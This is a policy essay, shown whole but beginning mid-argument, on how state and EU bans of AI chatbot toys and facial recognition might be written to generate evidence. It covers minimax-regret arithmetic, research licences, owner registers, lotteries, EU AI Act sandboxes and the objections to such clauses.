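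Let *f* be the share of would-be users who may have the toy. If the harm rate is really 1%, the best choice is full sale, worth 2 per would-be user. Allowing a share *f* is worth 2*f*, so the regret is 2 − 2*f*. If the rate is really 9%, the best choice is a full ban, worth 0, and allowing a share *f* costs 6*f*, so the regret is 6*f*. Rates in between give less regret than one end or the other. As *f* rises, the first regret shrinks and the second grows, so the greater of the two is smallest where they are equal:

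2 − 2*f* = 6*f*, which gives *f* = 1/4.

| Share of the market allowed | Regret if the harm rate is 1% | Regret if the harm rate is 9% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full ban) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All (full sale) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With 100,000 would-be users, a state could follow the rule by licensing 25,000 toys. That would be hard to defend to parents. If the harm rate turned out to be 9%, the toys would harm 2,250 children, and the legislature would have allowed it to limit a kind of regret that most people have never heard of. The rule also ignores how likely each harm rate is, so the licensed share is still a quarter of the market even if nearly everybody who has studied the toys thinks the true rate is close to 9%.

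The result also depends entirely on the two ends of the range. If critics persuaded the legislature that the rate could be as high as 19%, the worst case would be −16 per user and the share would fall to 2/18, or about 11%. If nobody knew anything about the rate, the range would be 0 to 100% and the share would be 3%. A market that small is the size of a trial, and it would be odd to allow it without recording what happened. The arithmetic leaves out the benefit of learning, so the case for a limited market is stronger than these figures suggest if somebody follows the children who get the toys.

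Expected value seems the best of the three rules when there is decent evidence from similar children, because an unlikely extreme doesn't decide the result. Minimax regret is more useful when legislators can't agree on any probabilities and can limit sales to part of the market. A burden of proof is easiest to write into a statute, but it settles much of the argument before anyone looks at the evidence.

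All three rules give the same answer once the whole range lies above or below the 3% break-even rate. A study that narrowed the range from 1–9% to 4–7% would settle the question in favour of the ban, and one that narrowed it to 1–2.5% would settle it in favour of sale. A larger study that left a range of 2–5% would not settle it, because the range would still include 3%. Before paying for research, legislators could ask whether any likely result would put the whole range on one side of 3%.

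### Bans that rest on rights or morals

Some people would keep a ban whatever the harm rate was. The European Commission says the practices in Article 5 "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and EU values". The ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022) opposes any police use of facial recognition "in principle". Senator Gounardes said much the same about chatbots in teddy bears when he first announced his bill.

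On such a view, a facial recognition search is wrong because the police have no right to treat everybody's face as evidence, and it would be just as wrong if it solved every murder. Opponents argue from both principle and performance. The ACLU of Virginia's letter also disputes the vendors' test results. Eye on Surveillance, the coalition behind the New Orleans ban, told Verite News that the first nine months of data had validated its warnings that the technology was ineffective. Those figures may have persuaded councillors who didn't share the group's principles, but this argument weakens if the software improves, and a group that relied on it would then have to explain why it still objected.

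Facts still matter to a ban that rests on rights, though mainly facts about whether the objection applies to the product rather than about the harm rate. The New York release argues that children under five cannot yet tell AI from humans, and someone could object to the toys because they think it is wrong to deceive a child in this way. Researchers can test what four-year-olds believe about a talking bear. If the bear regularly reminded them that it was a machine and few were deceived, this objection would no longer apply to that bear. The objection that a child's friends should be human would still apply.

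Another kind of indirect evidence is whether people obey the ban. New Orleans's ordinance was supposed to protect residents from live surveillance, and for two years it didn't. Someone who opposes facial recognition on principle has more reason to care about compliance than about the number of arrests.

Rights can also conflict, and then their defenders need facts about benefits. The AI Act generally forbids police from using live facial recognition in public places, but lets governments permit it for a few purposes, such as searching for an abducted child. That exception makes sense only if the cameras find children whom the police would otherwise have found too late, so reviewers would need to know how often that happens.

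## Can a ban be written so that it produces evidence?

Virginia ordered its police departments to report on their use of facial recognition, but almost none of them used it. A legislature that bans a product and asks for a report a few years later will also learn little, unless it lets some use continue or tracks use that began before the ban. Governments have tried several kinds of clauses that do this, mostly for products other than AI.

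### Licences, studies and registers

The simplest way to write such a ban is to include a research exemption with licences. In 1990 the British Parliament made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and set up a regulator that can license research projects one at a time. In 2016 the regulator let a team in London edit genes in donated embryos, on condition that nobody implanted them. A similar clause for chatbot toys would let researchers run play sessions and home trials. The state would need a few officials to run the scheme, and licensing would delay research, as it did with the cannabis trials, unless the law also set a deadline for decisions.

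A licence permits a study but doesn't fund it. When Congress banned the sale of new assault weapons and large magazines for ten years in 1994, it ordered the attorney general to report on the effects within 30 months. That was too soon, because the law let owners keep what they had and millions of large magazines stayed in circulation, so there was little to report about gun violence in 1997. Christopher Koper, who co-wrote that report, led a second study, published in 2004 shortly before the ban expired, and still thought it premature to judge the effect on gun crime. Congress let the ban lapse. A study needs a deadline late enough for effects to appear and early enough for legislators to read it before they vote.

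Because both toy laws also let owners keep what they have, the state could register those families so that researchers could ask them about sleep, loneliness and hours of play. England and Wales created a register to enforce their ban on the American XL Bully, a type of dog, and more than 50,000 owners registered to keep theirs legally. To have 400 families left after three years, at the dropout rate assumed earlier, the state would need about 950 at the start. Parents would have to trust the state with their children's names, and those who did might be more careful than most.

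### Reopening in steps

A ban that lets companies apply for authorisation to sell a product makes them pay for much of the evidence. California's bill had no such pathway, and the Reason Foundation complained that "no level of safety makes their product legal to sell". But a pathway needs a standard that somebody can meet. Some makers met the American standard for nicotine products, while nobody met New Zealand's standard for new drugs.

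Legislators can also reopen a market to a limited number of people and raise the number as evidence arrives, as in the model by Koh and Sanguanmoo. Switzerland has taken the first of these steps with cannabis. Since 2021 it has allowed trials in which up to 5,000 adults who already use the drug can buy it legally, while it stays illegal for everyone else. In Basel, about 370 people took part. Half could buy from pharmacies at once and the rest waited six months, which gave the researchers a comparison group. After six months, the difference in problematic use between the groups was not statistically significant.

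If more families wanted a toy than the limit allowed, the state could hold a lottery. Oregon did this in 2008, when about 90,000 people applied for some 10,000 places in its public health insurance, and researchers later compared winners with losers. A toy lottery would avoid the bias that arises because families who buy a $200 robot differ from families who don't, but it would be less precise than a trial. If 80% of winners bought the toy and 10% of losers got one in Nevada, the two groups would differ in ownership by 70 points instead of 100. A rise in loneliness from 20% to 22% would look like a rise to 21.4%, and the study would need about 26,500 children instead of 13,000.

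A state can also lift a ban region by region. In the late 1980s The Gambia added a hepatitis B vaccine to its childhood programme one vaccination team at a time, in random order, and children whose team had not yet started were the comparison group. If only one child in 20 owns a toy, its effect on a whole county would be too small to detect. Lifting a ban by region is suited to detecting harms that appear only when most of a class has a talking toy, but it exposes the most children.

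Data-sharing agreements can let a state that bans a product learn about its effects elsewhere without exposing more children to it. The World Health Organization has pooled reports of suspected drug reactions since 1968, so a country can learn about a medicine that its own pharmacies have never stocked. Texas has no comparable records of toy owners, so California would first have to pay for a survey there and agree on the questions.

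### What the EU allows

The European Union's AI Act has several testing clauses, and they treat its list of banned practices differently.

Two exemptions leave research outside the Act altogether. One covers testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The other covers systems built and used only for scientific research. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of scientists studying how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI, which no company may sell if it is likely to cause significant harm. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that a generally available system doesn't qualify for the second exemption just because somebody uses it in research. A psychologist could therefore build emotion-reading software for an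 experiment, but couldn't rely on that exemption to study the commercial package that employers would buy. American cannabis researchers had a similar problem when they could test only what the Mississippi farm grew.

Testing in real-world conditions means trying a system temporarily, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. Article 60, *Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, requires a written plan, registration, informed consent and the approval of a national authority. Unless national law provides otherwise, a test is treated as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. Participants can leave at any time and have their data deleted. A test may last six months and be extended once by another six, and the company must report serious incidents and the final outcome. Article 60 covers only high-risk systems and applies "without prejudice to the prohibitions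 under Article 5", so a company can't use it to test a banned practice on the public. Legislators kept the reference to Article 5 when they widened Article 60 in 2026.

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority can stop the test. A company that follows the plan in good faith pays no administrative fines for breaking the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes.

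Article 57 does not expressly exclude banned practices. Sandboxes are not limited to high-risk systems, and the protection from fines covers the whole Act. But Article 57 is meant to prepare systems for the market, and a system for a banned practice cannot be put on the market. The European Commission gives the example of a town that wants to test facial recognition on volunteers during carnival, and says the town must meet the Act's requirements in full unless it uses a sandbox or the Article 60 procedure. The example doesn't settle whether a sandbox can admit a banned system, because the Act bans live facial recognition in public places only for law enforcement. An authority that admitted a banned system would be taking a legal risk, and most would probably refuse.

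The EU's newest ban, on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented, deals with testing more directly. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the ban should not stop developers from improving image generation in general. Where national law permits, testers may also try to make a system produce the forbidden images of children, to check whether its safeguards work.

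Only one of the 27 EU member states had an AI regulatory sandbox in operation in May 2026, according to *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) identifies it as Spain's, which opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That briefing relies on a count from August 2025, when five other states were setting one up and 16 had announced no plans. The number depends on the definition, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had already described Denmark's as operational. Member states originally had until August 2026 to set one up, and legislators have given them another year.

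The Spanish authority used its first sandbox experience to publish guidance on complying with the Act, which helps companies but doesn't measure harm. The evidence for sandboxes elsewhere doesn't measure harm either. Companies that completed tests in a British sandbox for financial technology attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, which shows that investors liked them. Legislators also can't be sure what they could learn from any one EU test, because the authority's final report becomes public only if the company agrees.

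On 4 December the EU member governments adopted a non-binding recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. It calls for cross-border tests, better collection of results, and procedures to end harmful experiments, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

### Clauses for California and New York

Neither toy law would need rewriting. Five additional clauses, here in plain words, would give each legislature something to read before it votes.

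1. A university, hospital or public laboratory may make, buy, keep and lend chatbot toys under a licence from the state health department, but may not sell or advertise them. The department must decide within 60 days. No more than 7,000 toys may be out on loan at once.
2. The state will pay for a home trial and choose the researchers by open competition. They must publish their plan before they start and their results whatever they find. The report is due on 1 January 2030 in California and on 1 December 2030 in New York.
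3. Parents who already own a chatbot toy may join a confidential list and answer questions once a year. Nobody may use the list to enforce the ban.
4. A company whose servers answer chatbot toys in the state must count the toys and their hours of use each month, by the child's age, and keep the totals until a year after the ban ends.
5. The department will write a safety standard and revise it when the trial reports. If the trial finds a harm rate below a figure that this law states, the department may license a limited number of toys that meet the standard, and will hold a lottery if too many families apply.

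The limit of 7,000 toys is high enough for the larger of the two loneliness trials considered earlier, which needs 6,500. The smaller trial needs 4,700 families. If it cost $500 to recruit, interview and compensate each family, that trial would cost about $2.6 million including the toys, or roughly seven cents per Californian. The two states could share the cost by each recruiting half of the families and asking the same questions.

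The fourth clause requires only totals, so companies could still delete conversations after 90 days. The totals would also show how quickly people stop using the toys after a ban, which neither state will otherwise know.

California has little time to gather evidence before its ban ends on 1 January 2031. An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. If researchers recruited families until June and each child had the toy for a year, the last child would finish in mid-2029. That would leave six months for the analysis and then eight months for the legislature to act. If the bill passed in 2028 instead, the report would arrive on the day the ban ends.

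New York could act sooner, since a chapter amendment could restore the deleted study before any shop has to take products off its shelves. The restored study would need an earlier deadline, because the original report would have arrived after the last full session had begun.

Researchers in New York might be able to study the banned toys without a change to the statute. The act printed by the New York State Senate leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who "may" sue an operator, meaning anyone who operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. A university that lent AI teddy bears to families would probably count as an operator. A letter from the attorney general promising not to sue would give it reasonable protection, although a successor could withdraw the promise. In California, injured people can sue for themselves, so no official could give the same assurance. The permission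 has to be in the statute there, and it could replace the vague words "internal research" in the text that GovBuddy reproduces.

The list of owners is the most urgent clause, because legislators can still order a trial in 2027 but can't find families whose toys have already broken.

### Objections to the clauses

An exemption for research can become a way round a ban. The international moratorium on commercial whaling, which began in the 1980s, let governments issue permits to kill whales for science. Japan issued permits to its own programme, which killed about 3,600 minke whales in the Antarctic, and the meat was sold. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Japan to revoke the permits, noting that the programme had led to only two peer-reviewed papers. A toymaker could similarly call 50,000 customers "research participants". The first clause prevents this by banning sales, limiting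 the number of toys and leaving the decision to a department with nothing to sell. These limits deal with most of the objection, and the EU's AI Act already stops companies from escaping its rules by giving a product away or calling it a beta version.

Bias in studies that makers pay for is harder to remove. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. Legislators can avoid the problem by funding the research publicly. If they want makers to pay, they can leave the choice of researchers to someone else. Italian drug companies, for example, pay into a fund for independent research, at 5% of what they spend on promotion to doctors. A maker could still send the trial a more cautious version of its software than the one it plans to sell.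 To prevent this, a licence could require researchers to buy their toys anonymously from shops in other states, as PIRG did.

A pathway may also be unusable in practice. Legislators can reduce that risk by stating the required harm rate, limiting the fee and giving the department a deadline. But there is no agreed way to certify that a child's attachment to a toy is harmless, and legislation can't create one. The fifth clause therefore allows no toy to be licensed until the trial results are reported. A company with a good toy would have to wait until 2030 at the earliest, and some companies would give up.

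The most serious objection to a trial is that it would expose children to a product few families need. A cancer patient may accept a risky drug because the alternative is worse, but a child without a talking bear can play with an ordinary one. Researchers can lower the risk by starting with families on the owners' list, so that no child gets a toy who didn't already have one. They could ask a random half to put the toy in a cupboard for two months, much as economists paid Facebook users to leave the site. With 950 families, this study could detect a gap in loneliness of about eight percentage points, but would miss the two-point gap in the earlier example. It would also measure the effect of giving up the toy, which may differ from the effect of never having had it.

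To detect smaller effects, researchers would have to give toys to children who had none. Some parents would agree, and rules for stopping early would limit the harm. But a four-year-old can't weigh the risk, and the possible benefit to that child is small. The trial's value to the many children the next law will affect could justify it, so a legislator who intends to renew the ban whatever the researchers find shouldn't ask families to take part.
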